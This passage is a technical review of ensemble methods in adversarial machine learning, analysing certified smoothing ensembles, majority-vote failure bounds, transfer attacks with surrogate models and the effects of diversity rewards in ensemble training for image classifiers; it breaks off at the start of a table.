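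To raise p, Sadig and colleagues train each member with a different level of noise and on softened labels from a teacher network. They test two ways to combine the members' outputs. The first takes the geometric median of their probability vectors, which a minority of extreme outputs can't shift much. The second takes an average that gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy on validation data. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and a radius of 1, the weighted average certified 20% of images, compared with 11% for a single network and 16% for an earlier smoothed ensemble called SWEEN.

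They did not compare their method with DRT. Their best result at a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 is 15%, below the 21.9% that Yang and colleagues report for a single network, but the networks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

The number of noise samples also limits the certified radius, because p has to be estimated from them. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ, and no ensemble can exceed it. With σ = 0.25, this limit is about 0.95, which would explain why neither the single network nor any ensemble tested by Sadig and colleagues had any certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

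### Majority votes with shared errors

The Rashomon-set paper bounds the failure rate of a majority vote without using gradients at all. Its Theorem C.6 concerns an odd number m of models that each misclassify a perturbed input with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If their errors are independent, the vote fails with probability at most

(2√(p(1 − p)))^m.

For p = 0.3 and eleven members, the bound is 0.38, although the true failure rate is about 0.08. The bound falls below the single-member error rate of 0.3 only with fifteen or more members, and with 101 members it is about 0.00015.

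Theorem C.7 allows correlated errors. If the correlation between any two members' errors is at most c in absolute value, the probability that the vote fails is at most

V/(V + m(½ − p)²), where V = p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)c).

The proof uses only the mean and variance of the number of members that fail. V is an upper limit on that variance divided by m, and Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that at least half the members fail. For members with an error rate of 0.3, the bound takes the following values.

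| Members | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 101 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Limit for large m | 0 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

As m grows, the bound approaches

1/(1 + (½ − p)²/(p(1 − p)c)).

For p = 0.3, the fraction in the denominator is 0.04/(0.21c). A correlation of 0.1 gives a limit of about 0.34, which is worse than the 0.3 of a single member, and a correlation of 0.01 gives about 0.05. Even with unlimited members, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is below about 0.08.

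An ensemble can do as badly as this bound allows. Suppose half the members of a very large ensemble, or marginally more, fail on 34% of inputs, and about 19.5% of them fail on each of the remaining inputs. If the failing members are chosen at random for each input, the average error is 0.3, the correlation is 0.1 and the vote fails on 34% of inputs, which matches the bound. A tighter bound would therefore need more information than error rates and pairwise correlations. This one is already tighter than Theorem 1 of Ortega and colleagues, which gives 0.44 for the same ensemble.

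### When the attacker chooses the perturbation

Both vote theorems model the attack as a function that assigns a perturbation, possibly a random one, to each input, and all members receive the same perturbed input. The paper doesn't specify whether the attacker chooses this function before or after the defender picks the ensemble. The algebra is valid in either case, because p and c are the members' error rate and correlation under whichever attack is used. But the paper assumes values for p and c instead of deriving them, and which values are plausible depends on who chooses first.

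Choosing ensemble members at random doesn't by itself justify the independence assumption in Theorem C.6. Suppose the attack comes first and the defender then draws members at random from a large set of models. The draws are independent on any one input, but errors are still correlated across inputs because some perturbed inputs fool more models than others. If the attack fools 10% of the models on half the inputs and 50% on the rest, the average error is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, which is already too high for the theorem to guarantee a benefit.

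An adaptive attacker can make the vote fail far more often at the same average error rate, because fooling a bare majority is enough. Suppose the attacker of a 101-member ensemble can fool 51 members, different ones each time, on 60% of the inputs and none on the others. The average error is again about 0.3, but the vote fails on 60% of inputs. The correlation under this attack is about 0.28, and the theorem correctly gives a bound of about 0.6. A defender who estimated the correlation from clean errors, or from perturbations made against another model, could calculate a much lower bound that doesn't hold. If the attacker can fool a majority on every input, the average error exceeds one half and the theorem doesn't apply.

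The paper mainly proposes switching models after detecting an attack. For two models under 0/1 loss, the difference in error rate on the attacked inputs can't exceed the share of those inputs on which they disagree. A replacement that reduces the error rate from 60% to 20% must therefore disagree with the old model on at least 40% of them. Disagreement doesn't guarantee a lower error rate, since the two models may output different wrong classes. According to the paper, attackers could also target several released models at once, but this would be difficult in practice.

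### One network against two

The vote theorems start from the error rate of a typical member, whereas Deng and Mu aim to compare an ensemble with a single network. Their Theorem 4.1 covers ensembles of two fully connected networks, where the combiner either averages the two probabilities for each class or takes the larger one. It states that such an ensemble has a lower expected 0/1 loss than one network on what they call ambiguous pairs.

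An ambiguous pair is two examples from different classes that lie very close together. The maximum distance between them depends on the number of classes, limits on the networks' weights and loss curvature, and an adjustable constant J > 2. Deng and Mu focus on these pairs because adversarial training flattens the loss around each example, which makes nearby examples from different classes harder to separate.

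They also require every network to be "acceptable" on the pairs. For each example in a pair, there must be at least a 42.5% probability that the network classifies that example correctly with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J and wrongly puts its neighbour in the same class with a score of at most 0.5 + 1/J. The scores for the remaining classes must be small. The 42.5% comes from solving a polynomial inequality in the proof.

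A simple case shows why averaging helps. Let J = 10, so that the threshold is 0.6, and suppose each network gets exactly one example of each pair right, with either equally likely. It gives the correct class a score of 0.7 on that example and 0.45 on the other, where the wrong class gets 0.55. A single network's error rate is 50%. If two networks are right on different examples, the correct class has an average score of 0.575 on both, so the ensemble makes no mistake. If they are right on the same example, the ensemble still gets the other wrong. If the networks err independently, these two cases are equally likely, and the expected error rate falls to 25%.

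Deng and Mu describe the assumption as excluding classifiers that do badly, and they give 42.5% as an example of a minimum accuracy. As written, it also excludes classifiers that do well. It requires the network to be right on only the first example of a pair with a probability of at least 42.5%, and on only the second with at least the same probability. These outcomes can't occur together, so the network must get exactly one of the two right with a probability of at least 85%, which limits its accuracy on these examples to 57.5%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a network that usually separates such pairs.

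The comparison with a single network is also narrow. The theorem averages over one family of networks, which includes the single network and both ensemble members. If all three are drawn in the same way, the single network's expected loss equals the expected average loss of the members. The result is still informative, because combining members is not generally guaranteed to reduce 0/1 loss. But it doesn't show that two networks outperform the best network in the family, or one larger network with the same total compute.

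The inequality also doesn't account for an attacker, because it compares errors on the pairs from the dataset rather than on the worst points in their perturbation regions. The theorem sets no minimum for how many examples belong to ambiguous pairs, so the reduction in error over a whole dataset could be tiny. Deng and Mu use the result to motivate a training method, iGAT, and list the extension to more than two members as future work.

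## The same decomposition applied to transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses an ensemble of surrogate models against an unseen target. Yao and colleagues analyse this case by exchanging the roles of models and data in learning theory. The attacker fits one perturbed input to a sample of models so that it will fool new models, just as ordinary training fits a model to a sample of examples so that it will do well on new examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) had already used this analogy in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, crediting it to earlier work on attacks. Yao and colleagues turn it into definitions and theorems.

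### Transferability error

Suppose the surrogates and the target all come from one distribution of models, such as the networks that a training procedure might produce. The population loss of a perturbed input is its expected loss over this distribution, and the surrogate loss is its average loss over the attacker's m surrogates. The attacker wants a high population loss but can only compute the surrogate loss, so they choose the input in the perturbation region with the highest surrogate loss. The transferability error is what this choice costs them:

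transferability error = highest population loss in the region − population loss of the chosen input.

The two linear models from the first section, 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂, can serve as the whole population, with each equally likely. The input is again (1, 1), with label 1 and a limit of 0.1 on the change to each coordinate. Moving the input to (1.1, 0.9) gives each model a loss of 0.09. No allowed input has a higher average loss, so the transferability error is zero. Moving it to (1.1, 1.1) instead gives each model a loss of only 0.01, so the error is 0.08.

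An attack can have a small transferability error and still fail. If no perturbation in the region harms many models, even the best perturbation has a low population loss.

Lemma 3.2 limits the error to twice the largest gap between population loss and surrogate loss at any input. The chosen input has at least as high a surrogate loss as the best one. If its population loss is lower, the surrogate loss must be too high at the chosen input, too low at the best one, or both.

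### Vulnerability and diversity

For squared loss, Theorem 4.1 splits the population loss of a perturbed input into two terms:

population loss = (mean prediction − label)² + variance of the predictions.

Yao and colleagues call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. The transferability error is the highest population loss in the region minus both terms. The proof is the same as for Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, except that the whole distribution of models replaces the ensemble's members.

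Diversity enters the defender's and the attacker's losses with opposite signs because they care about different terms of this identity. A defender who averages the members wants a low ensemble loss, which is the average member loss minus the diversity. An attacker whose target is a single unknown model wants a high average loss, which is the loss of the mean prediction plus the diversity. At (1.1, 0.9), averaging the two linear models gives the defender zero loss, but attacking either model alone causes a loss of 0.09, all of it from diversity.

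Yao and colleagues conclude from the theorem that attackers should choose strong, diverse surrogates. The theorem alone doesn't support this advice, because its diversity term is the variance over the whole population of models, which the choice of surrogates affects only through the resulting perturbation. The surrogates' loss splits in the same way, and Yao and colleagues also prove a version of this split for cross-entropy. But raising the surrogates' loss may not raise the target's. For example, adding one surrogate with wildly wrong outputs raises both the surrogates' diversity and their average loss without making the target easier to fool.

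A high squared loss can also overstate an attack's success. Suppose the label is 1 and a model is wrong when its output is negative. If every model outputs −1, the population loss is 4 and every model is wrong. If half output −1 and half output 3, the loss is still 4, but only half are wrong. The loss is all vulnerability in the first case and all diversity in the second.

A linear example gives a better reason to use different surrogates. Suppose each model's score for the true class has a gradient made up of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 2, all at right angles to one another. The Euclidean perturbation of length ε that most lowers the average score of m surrogates lowers the score of an unseen model by

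ε/√(1 + 4/m).

The perturbation's component along the shared part is 0.45ε for one surrogate, 0.71ε for four and 0.89ε for sixteen. As the attacker adds surrogates, their individual parts increasingly cancel, so less of the perturbation goes to features that the target doesn't have. Sixteen copies of one surrogate give only 0.45ε because their individual parts are identical and don't cancel. A defender needs a different kind of diversity, in which the models have a smaller shared part, because a perturbation along that part harms every model.

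*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports a similar pattern for defenders who replace a model under attack. In tests with small neural networks on three tabular datasets, stronger attacks led the paper's selection procedure to choose replacements less similar to the attacked model.

### Whether the two terms trade off

Yao and colleagues claim that an attacker can't maximise vulnerability and diversity at the same time. They compare this with the bias-variance trade-off, but they don't prove the claim, and it doesn't follow from the identity. The two terms add up to the population loss, which the attacker is trying to raise, so both can grow. For example, suppose the label is 1 and a perturbation changes the outputs of two models from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.5 and −0.5. Vulnerability then rises from 0.09 to 1 and diversity from 0.04 to 0.25.

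A trade-off requires a further constraint, which the perturbation region can supply. For the pair 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂, vulnerability is highest when both coordinates move the same way and diversity is highest when they move in opposite directions, so the attacker has to choose between them. For the pair x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 0) with label 1, vulnerability depends only on the change in the first coordinate, and diversity only on the change in the second. Under the max norm with ε = 0.1, the attacker can move to (1.1, 0.1) and raise both terms to their maximum of 0.01. Under the Euclidean norm with the same ε, the two terms can sum to at most 0.01, so the same two models have a strict trade-off.

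Limits on the outputs can have a similar effect. If the outputs are probabilities of the true class with mean p, vulnerability is (1 − p)² and diversity is at most p(1 − p). As an attack lowers p from 1 to 0.5, both vulnerability and the upper bound on diversity rise. Below 0.5, vulnerability keeps rising while the bound falls towards zero. The attacker still gains by lowering p further, because the sum of vulnerability and diversity is at least (1 − p)², which reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.

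The attacker needs only a high sum of the two terms, so a decrease in one doesn't matter if the other increases by the same amount. Defenders are in a harder position because training lowers the average member loss, which also lowers the upper limit on diversity. A successful attack raises both the average member loss and that limit.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that bias and variance can rise together in deep networks and that diversity in their experiments didn't follow the classical pattern.

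### An upper bound on the error

Theorem 4.3 bounds the transferability error using the number of surrogates, their complexity and their dependence on one another. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and B. With the theorem's free parameter set to 2, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the surrogates:

transferability error ≤ 4R + B·√[ (36/m) · ln(4√(2H)/η) ].

R is a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a learner can fit random labels. Here the labels are coin flips, one for each surrogate. For each set of flips, we find the input that maximises the total loss of the "heads" surrogates minus that of the "tails" surrogates. R is this maximum divided by m and averaged over the flips. If every subset of surrogates had an input that gave those surrogates loss B and the others no loss, R would be B/2. The bound would then be at least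 2B, which is useless because the transferability error can't exceed B.

For fully connected networks, Lemma 4.2 gives an upper bound on R that grows with the product of the layers' weight norms and shrinks as 1/√m. This bound is the basis for the advice to use more surrogates, and simpler ones when they overfit. It is very loose. For 18 three-layer networks with a weight norm of 2 in each layer and inputs of length up to 10, the bound is about 57.

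H is a Hellinger integral, which here measures the dependence among surrogates. Let P be the joint probability of a particular set of surrogates and Q the probability of that set if the attacker drew each surrogate independently. H is the sum of P²/Q over all possible sets. It equals 1 when the surrogates are independent and grows as they become more dependent. If an attacker draws one of 1,000 equally likely models and uses 18 copies of it, H is 1,000¹⁷.

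With η = 0.05, the second term of the bound is about 11B for these 18 copies and 3.1B for 18 independent surrogates. Even with independent surrogates, this term falls below B only when there are at least 171 of them, or about 92 with the best choice of the free parameter. Such numbers are hard to reach because, as *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) points out, calculating gradients for many models at once takes a lot of time and resources. The bound gives reason to expect that more, simpler and less dependent surrogates help, but it guarantees nothing for ensembles of realistic size.

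The published proof also has a gap. One step swaps individual surrogates between two separately drawn sets and assumes that this leaves the distribution of the sets unchanged, which is true only if the surrogates within each set are independent. For example, swapping one of 18 copies would create a mixed set that could never be drawn. The theorem still holds, because one can first prove the bound for independent surrogates and then apply Hölder's inequality. If an event has probability q for independent surrogates, its probability for the actual surrogates is at most √(Hq).

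Yao and colleagues' example meant to show that dependence can be harmless has a more serious problem. In it, k key models matter for the attack, and the attacker samples the other m − k surrogates from them. They conclude that the second term still vanishes for large m if k grows more slowly than m, but their calculation lets the other surrogates take any parameter values. If those surrogates are copies of the key models, ln H grows roughly in proportion to m, and the term does not vanish.

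Yao and colleagues prove a second bound, on the expected gap between the surrogate loss and the loss on unseen models. It uses mutual information to measure how much the perturbed input reveals about the surrogates. A perturbation tailored to their peculiarities reveals a lot and is likely to transfer badly. The bound also includes 2B times the total variation distance between P and Q, so adding surrogates helps little if they remain strongly dependent.

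Both bounds assume that the target comes from the same distribution as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues suggest widening the distribution, for example to all models with a low error rate. The surrogates must then be representative of that wider set, and a collection of convolutional networks is not representative if the target may be a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture.

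### Experiments with small networks

Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The six architectures were fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers. The researchers trained each architecture in nine versions, combining three image transformations with three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The target was a separately trained ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network.

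As the attack ran for more steps, its success rate and the measured vulnerability rose on all three datasets. Diversity was about a tenth as large as vulnerability. It first rose and then fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, diversity kept rising for fully connected networks, while for convolutional networks it fell under weak weight decay and rose under strong weight decay.

In a second test, increasing the number of surrogates to as many as 18 made the attacks succeed more often. Vulnerability and diversity both rose on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell, but it was about a hundred times smaller than vulnerability, so doubling it would have raised the total loss by only about 1%.

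These results support the advice to use more surrogates, although the type of surrogate changed along with the number. Yao and colleagues added the fully connected networks before the convolutional ones, so the larger ensembles also contained models more like the ResNet-18 target. The results provide little evidence about diversity, because it contributed so little to the loss. Using different surrogates may still have improved the perturbations, but the variance term doesn't measure that benefit.

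Another test limited the norm of each weight vector to control complexity. The table gives classification accuracy under attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The averages by network type come from the six individual results at each limit.

| Norm limit | Fully connected | Convolutional | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.95% | 98.16% | 92.05% |
| 0.5 | 67.24% | 97.50% | 82.37% |
| 1 | 58.90% | 96.79% | 77.85% |
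| 2 | 61.09% | 96.77% | 78.93% |
| 4 | 61.42% | 96.79% | 79.11% |
| 5 | 62.78% | 98.12% | 80.45% |

The attack was strongest at a moderate limit of 1. Almost all of the effect came from the fully connected networks, since accuracy in the convolutional columns stayed between about 97% and 98%. Average accuracy differs by less than three percentage points between limits of 1 and 5, and the results have no error margins. The much larger difference between 0.1 and 1 may simply mean that very tight limits produce poor surrogates.

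On ImageNet, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned three surrogates with a loss that encourages sparse outputs and also reduced their weight norms. Across three attacks and eight targets, success rates rose in 19 of 24 comparisons, usually by less than three percentage points. This fits the advice to use simpler models, but lower complexity may not explain the whole improvement, because the new loss also changed the surrogates' outputs and the weight norm of one surrogate, Inception-V3, fell by only 1.4%.

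### Raising or reducing surrogate diversity

Researchers who study transfer attacks disagree about whether differences among surrogate models help. Xiong and colleagues found that the gradient directions of different ImageNet models had very little in common. They argue that averaging the models' outputs doesn't account for this variance, so the search can settle on a perturbation that overfits the surrogates. Their attack, SVRE, reduces the gradient variance during the search. AdaEA, a 2023 attack, also filters out disparities between the surrogates' gradients.

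Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*. They argue that suppressing these differences works when surrogates and target have similar architectures but lowers the success rate when a convolutional ensemble attacks a transformer. Their attack, SMER, lets each surrogate contribute separately and learns how much weight to give it. The table shows average success rates for four convolutional surrogates, using the strongest of the four base attacks they tested.

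| Method | Adversarially trained convolutional networks | Robust vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.1% | 57.9% |
| SVRE | 93.0% | 71.6% |
| AdaEA | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| SMER | 96.4% | 83.3% |

SMER's lead over SVRE is larger on transformers, as Tang and colleagues would expect, although rates above 93% on the other targets left little room for improvement. But SVRE also beat plain averaging, the usual method, by almost 14 points on transformers, so reducing gradient variance did no harm by that comparison. SMER's learned weights may account for part of its lead. The ImageNet tests by Yao and colleagues better support Tang and colleagues' view, because SVRE fooled one standard transformer 32.4% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a basic ensemble attack.

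The two sides of the dispute may mean different things by diversity. This explanation is more likely than the trade-off Yao and colleagues propose, in which one side raises vulnerability and the other raises diversity, because those two terms need not conflict. In the linear example, doubling the individual parts of the gradients makes four surrogates differ more but reduces their effect on an unseen model from 0.71ε to 0.45ε. Adding independent surrogates increases the effect. A large spread between gradients can therefore hurt an attacker even though independence helps. Similarly, ordinary training benefits from both varied data and steady gradient estimates.

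It is also unclear why SVRE outperforms plain averaging. Plain averaging already follows the exact gradient of the combined surrogates, so SVRE can't improve on it by estimating that gradient more precisely. Some of SVRE's advantage may come from the additional updates it makes within each step.

Similarity between a surrogate and the target is separate from similarity among surrogates. Yao and colleagues cite the theory behind TRS as suggesting that less similar gradients improve transferability. The bounds on transfer between two models suggest the opposite, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* accordingly describes TRS as a defence that lowers gradient similarity to reduce transfer. An attacker benefits from surrogates that differ from one another but still share weaknesses with the target.

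*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* links transferability to two properties other than diversity: a flat loss landscape around the perturbed input, so that the loss stays high if the target's landscape is slightly shifted, and closeness to a local optimum of each surrogate. The paper's attack, CWA, aims for both.

Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tries to combine the two views, in part by giving more weight to surrogates whose gradients agree with the others. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead selects surrogates with dissimilar gradients. A review and benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), credits SVRE, AdaEA and CWA with high success rates but also concludes from SMER's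 results that carefully controlled diversity can help further. It finds that ensembles made from variants of a single network tend to do worse than other ensembles, and attributes this largely to their limited diversity. The linear example would predict the same, because variants of one network share most of its peculiarities, which averaging can't cancel out.

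## Why more diversity can mean more loss: overfitting and underfitting

Yao and colleagues warn, in discussing their inequality for defences, that an ensemble whose loss on perturbed inputs gets very small may overfit those inputs and lose diversity. They add that maximising diversity instead may make the ensemble underfit those inputs and raise its loss. This argument is informal and needs qualifying. A very close fit does remove diversity on the training data, but overfitted members can still disagree strongly on new inputs. Forcing members to disagree always hurts their individual performance to some degree, but whether it also hurts the ensemble's depends on what the members output and how strongly training enforces the disagreement.

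### Close fits and diversity on the training data

Diversity on an input can't exceed the members' average loss on it, so members that all fit an input almost perfectly must almost agree. Yao and colleagues infer this agreement from a small ensemble loss, which doesn't guarantee it. For example, if two members output 1.4 and 0.6 for a label of 1, the ensemble loss is 0 but the diversity is 0.16. The inference does hold when the combiner averages probabilities, because the mean probability of the true class can approach 1 only if nearly all members give that class a probability close to 1.

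In adversarial training, the limit applies to the whole perturbation region. If every member has an adversarial loss of at most 0.01 at a training example, no point in the region gives any member a higher loss, so diversity is at most 0.01 throughout the region. The gap between the members' average adversarial loss and the ensemble's adversarial loss can't exceed 0.01 either. Members that have fitted only the perturbations PGD found may still disagree elsewhere in the region.

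However, members can fit the training data closely without overfitting. For example, the members f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x² both exactly fit two training examples, x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, so their diversity on the training data is zero. At x = 0.5 they output 0.5 and 0.25, which gives a diversity of about 0.016. If the label there is 0.4, the average member loss is also about 0.016, but averaging the outputs removes almost all of it, leaving an ensemble loss of about 0.0006.

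An ensemble's diversity on new inputs can be at most its members' average loss on those inputs. Overfitting raises that loss, so the members can disagree more. Whether they do depends on whether they have learned different chance patterns from the training data.

With decision trees, more diversity often goes with lower loss. On the California house prices, Wood and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.47 for a single tree with at most eight levels and 0.35 for the average of thirty such trees. Thirty trees of unlimited depth, which can follow the training data much more closely, reached 0.30. A random forest, which also randomises how each tree splits the data, reached 0.28. Both changes made the trees vary more from one training sample to the next, but averaging cancelled nearly all of the extra variance. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity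 in Deep Ensembles*, likewise found that deeper trees made random forests more diverse and that the most diverse forest was the best.

### Robust overfitting

Engineers commonly train large networks for as long as possible, because longer training on clean data rarely makes them worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that overfitting during adversarial training greatly reduces robustness on test data. They found this on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for both max-norm and Euclidean attacks.

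Rice and colleagues also tried regularisation and data augmentation, but no single remedy did significantly better than early stopping, which ends training before the model overfits. They then checked whether the overfitting could be due to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Double descent did occur in adversarially trained networks, but it couldn't explain the overfitting.

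Yao and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting happens because the perturbed inputs become too simple for the network that generates them. They measure simplicity with the Rademacher complexity from the previous section, which for a single network equals half the difference between the highest and lowest loss the attacker can reach. This is close to zero whenever the network fits the whole perturbation region, so a low value reflects the network's fit to its training data and doesn't explain why the loss on test data rises. Their proposed remedy, training on perturbations that transfer better to other models, could still work.

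Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, construct infinitely many large networks that reach arbitrarily low adversarial training loss and still have low adversarial error on new data. The result requires good data, well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation level. Some gap between performance on training and test data is still unavoidable, and the required network size depends on how smooth the target function is. Because the proof constructs the networks directly, it doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training would find them.

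Robust overfitting leaves an ensemble with almost no diversity on perturbed training inputs, but it raises the adversarial loss on test inputs, which allows more diversity there. Combining the members can recover some of the lost robustness only if they fail on different perturbations.

Once every member fits the perturbed training inputs, a training method that rewards diversity can hardly change the members without worsening their fit. Similarly, joint training hardly raised diversity in Ortega and colleagues' ResNet20 ensembles, which fit their training data closely. Early stopping leaves some training loss, so the reward can still have some effect.

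### The price of forced disagreement

Diversity can't exceed the average member loss, so forcing a diversity of 0.16 on a training example also forces an average member loss of at least 0.16. The members must then underfit that example, though the ensemble may or may not.

| Member outputs (label 1) | Average member loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
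| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Moving the second output from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.12 to the diversity but 0.28 to the average member loss, so the ensemble gets worse. The members in the last row are just as diverse, but their errors cancel because one output is above the label and the other below.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so no member can overshoot a label of 1 to compensate for another that falls short. Let μ be the mean probability that the members give to the true class. Each probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is at most p, and the mean of the squares is at most μ. The variance is the mean of the squares minus μ², which gives

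diversity ≤ μ(1 − μ).

High diversity therefore prevents the mean μ from getting close to 1. The table shows the highest possible μ for several levels of diversity, and the lowest loss that this μ allows for an ensemble that averages probabilities.

| Diversity | Highest mean probability | Lowest squared loss | Lowest cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
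| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

An ensemble reaches these minimums only if every member gives the true class a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For a diversity of 0.16, four members out of five must give it a probability of 1 and the fifth a probability of 0. With two members, the minimum loss is higher. Both are equally far from their mean, and neither can be more than 1 − μ above it, so diversity can't exceed (1 − μ)², which is the ensemble's squared loss. A diversity of 0.16 then means a loss of at least 0.16 instead of 0.04.

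This need not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. An ensemble with a mean probability of 0.8 for the true class still predicts that class, but with a smaller margin against attack. In a two-class problem, lowering the mean from 1 to 0.8 reduces the margin between the classes from 1 to 0.6. For members with smoothness β = 1 and an attack radius of 0.2, this lowers the maximum length of the mean margin gradient allowed by the sufficient condition of Yang and colleagues from 4.8 to 2.8. The members' gradients would have to cancel more, or be shorter, to make up for the disagreement in their outputs.

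Logits have no upper limit, so averaging them avoids this problem. In a two-class task, two members with logits of 10 and −2 have the same average logit as two members with logits of 4, so the ensemble loss is about 0.02 in both cases. The average member loss is 1.06 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

### How strongly to reward diversity

A common way to train for diversity is to minimise

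average member loss − λ · diversity,

where λ now stands for the weight on diversity. If diversity is the exact gap between average member loss and ensemble loss, this objective can also be written in two other ways:

- ensemble loss + (1 − λ) · diversity
- (1 − λ) · average member loss + λ · ensemble loss.

At λ = 0, each member trains independently. At λ = 1, training minimizes only the ensemble loss, as if the members were parts of one large model. Between these values, the objective penalizes disagreement less than independent training does, but if two sets of members have the same combined output, the objective is still lower for the set whose members agree more.

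The difference is easiest to see under squared loss, with pairs of members whose predictions average to the label, 1. All three pairs below have an ensemble loss of zero.

| Member outputs | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.016 |
| 11 and −9 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −10 |

Below 1, the pair that agrees has the lowest objective. At 1, all three pairs have the same objective, even though two of the members are useless alone. Above 1, training can lower the objective without limit by pushing the members further apart.

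Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, prove that the objective can fall without limit at any λ above 1 for every loss that has no upper limit, including cross-entropy with averaged probabilities. Brown and colleagues had earlier given a looser limit of m/(m − 1) for regression with m members. When λ is below that value, changing one member while holding the others fixed can't lower the objective without limit. With two members the limit is 2, but at λ = 1.5 the objective still falls without limit if both members move in opposite directions.

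The theorem doesn't cover the squared loss of a probability, which can't exceed 1, but a weight above 1 still distorts training. At λ = 2, a large ensemble in which every member is certain of the true class has an objective of 0. If a quarter of the members instead give that class a probability of 0, the ensemble loss is 0.0625 and the diversity is 0.1875, so the objective falls to −0.125. Training would therefore favor making a quarter of the members confidently wrong on inputs that the ensemble could fit perfectly.

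For squared loss, Jeffares and colleagues also show that training with a weight below 1 is equivalent to training each member independently towards an adjusted label. Working out the gradient gives an adjusted label of

y + λ/(1 − λ) · (y − f̄).

If the label is 1 and the ensemble outputs 0.7, the members train towards 1.3 at λ = 0.5 and towards 3.7 at λ = 0.9. The adjustment grows very quickly as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1, training applies the same correction to every member's output, so it doesn't reduce the differences between them.

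### When encouragement helps and when it hurts

Abe and colleagues tested how rewarding or penalising diversity affects small and large networks. They trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities predicted by its four members (three on ImageNet). The small architectures were LeNet and ResNet 8, and the large ones included ResNet 18 and DenseNet. They added one of four diversity terms to the training objective. One was the exact gap used above, another was essentially the variance used by Ortega and colleagues, and the other two measured how far the members' probability distributions diverged.

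Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse, and another 29% showed no significant change. Penalising diversity had nearly the reverse effect. It harmed 56% of 82 small-network ensembles and helped only 4%, while 74% of 149 large-network ensembles did about as well as before or better.

The ImageNet experiments used ensembles of three ResNet 18 networks and the exact gap. Here the weight λ has the meaning given above, and a negative weight penalises diversity.

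| Weight λ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70.16% |
| 0.5 | 71.10% |
| 0 | 71.49% |
| −0.1 | 71.37% |

The reward did increase diversity on test data, so the failures don't mean that it had no effect. Abe and colleagues attribute them to where the extra disagreement appears. As they strengthened the reward, a growing share of the most diverse predictions fell on images that an ordinarily trained ensemble classified correctly. On such images, disagreement can only lower the mean probability of the true class. Disagreement can do more harm in large networks because they classify most images correctly and with high confidence, while small networks make more mistakes that it can correct.

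Abe and colleagues tested two predictions of this explanation, and both held. The first was that large regression networks can benefit from a diversity reward, because regression outputs have no upper limit. The second was that the reward does less harm to networks trained with softened labels, which discourage near-certain predictions.

With cross-entropy, the gap that Abe and colleagues use to measure diversity depends only on the probability that each member gives the true class. Two members that both give this class 0.7 but split the remaining 0.3 differently among the wrong classes therefore have a gap of zero, although Abe and colleagues write that this happens only if all members make the same prediction. Such disagreement doesn't affect the ensemble's cross-entropy, so a defence could encourage it without the increase in loss that they describe.

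### Disagreement that cancels only on the training data

Jeffares and colleagues studied why minimising the ensemble loss directly tends to give worse ensembles than training the members independently. They compared λ = 0 with λ = 1 on ImageNet for eight combinations of architecture and ensemble size. Independent training did better in all eight, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. The table shows four of these comparisons.

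| Architecture | Members | Independent | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
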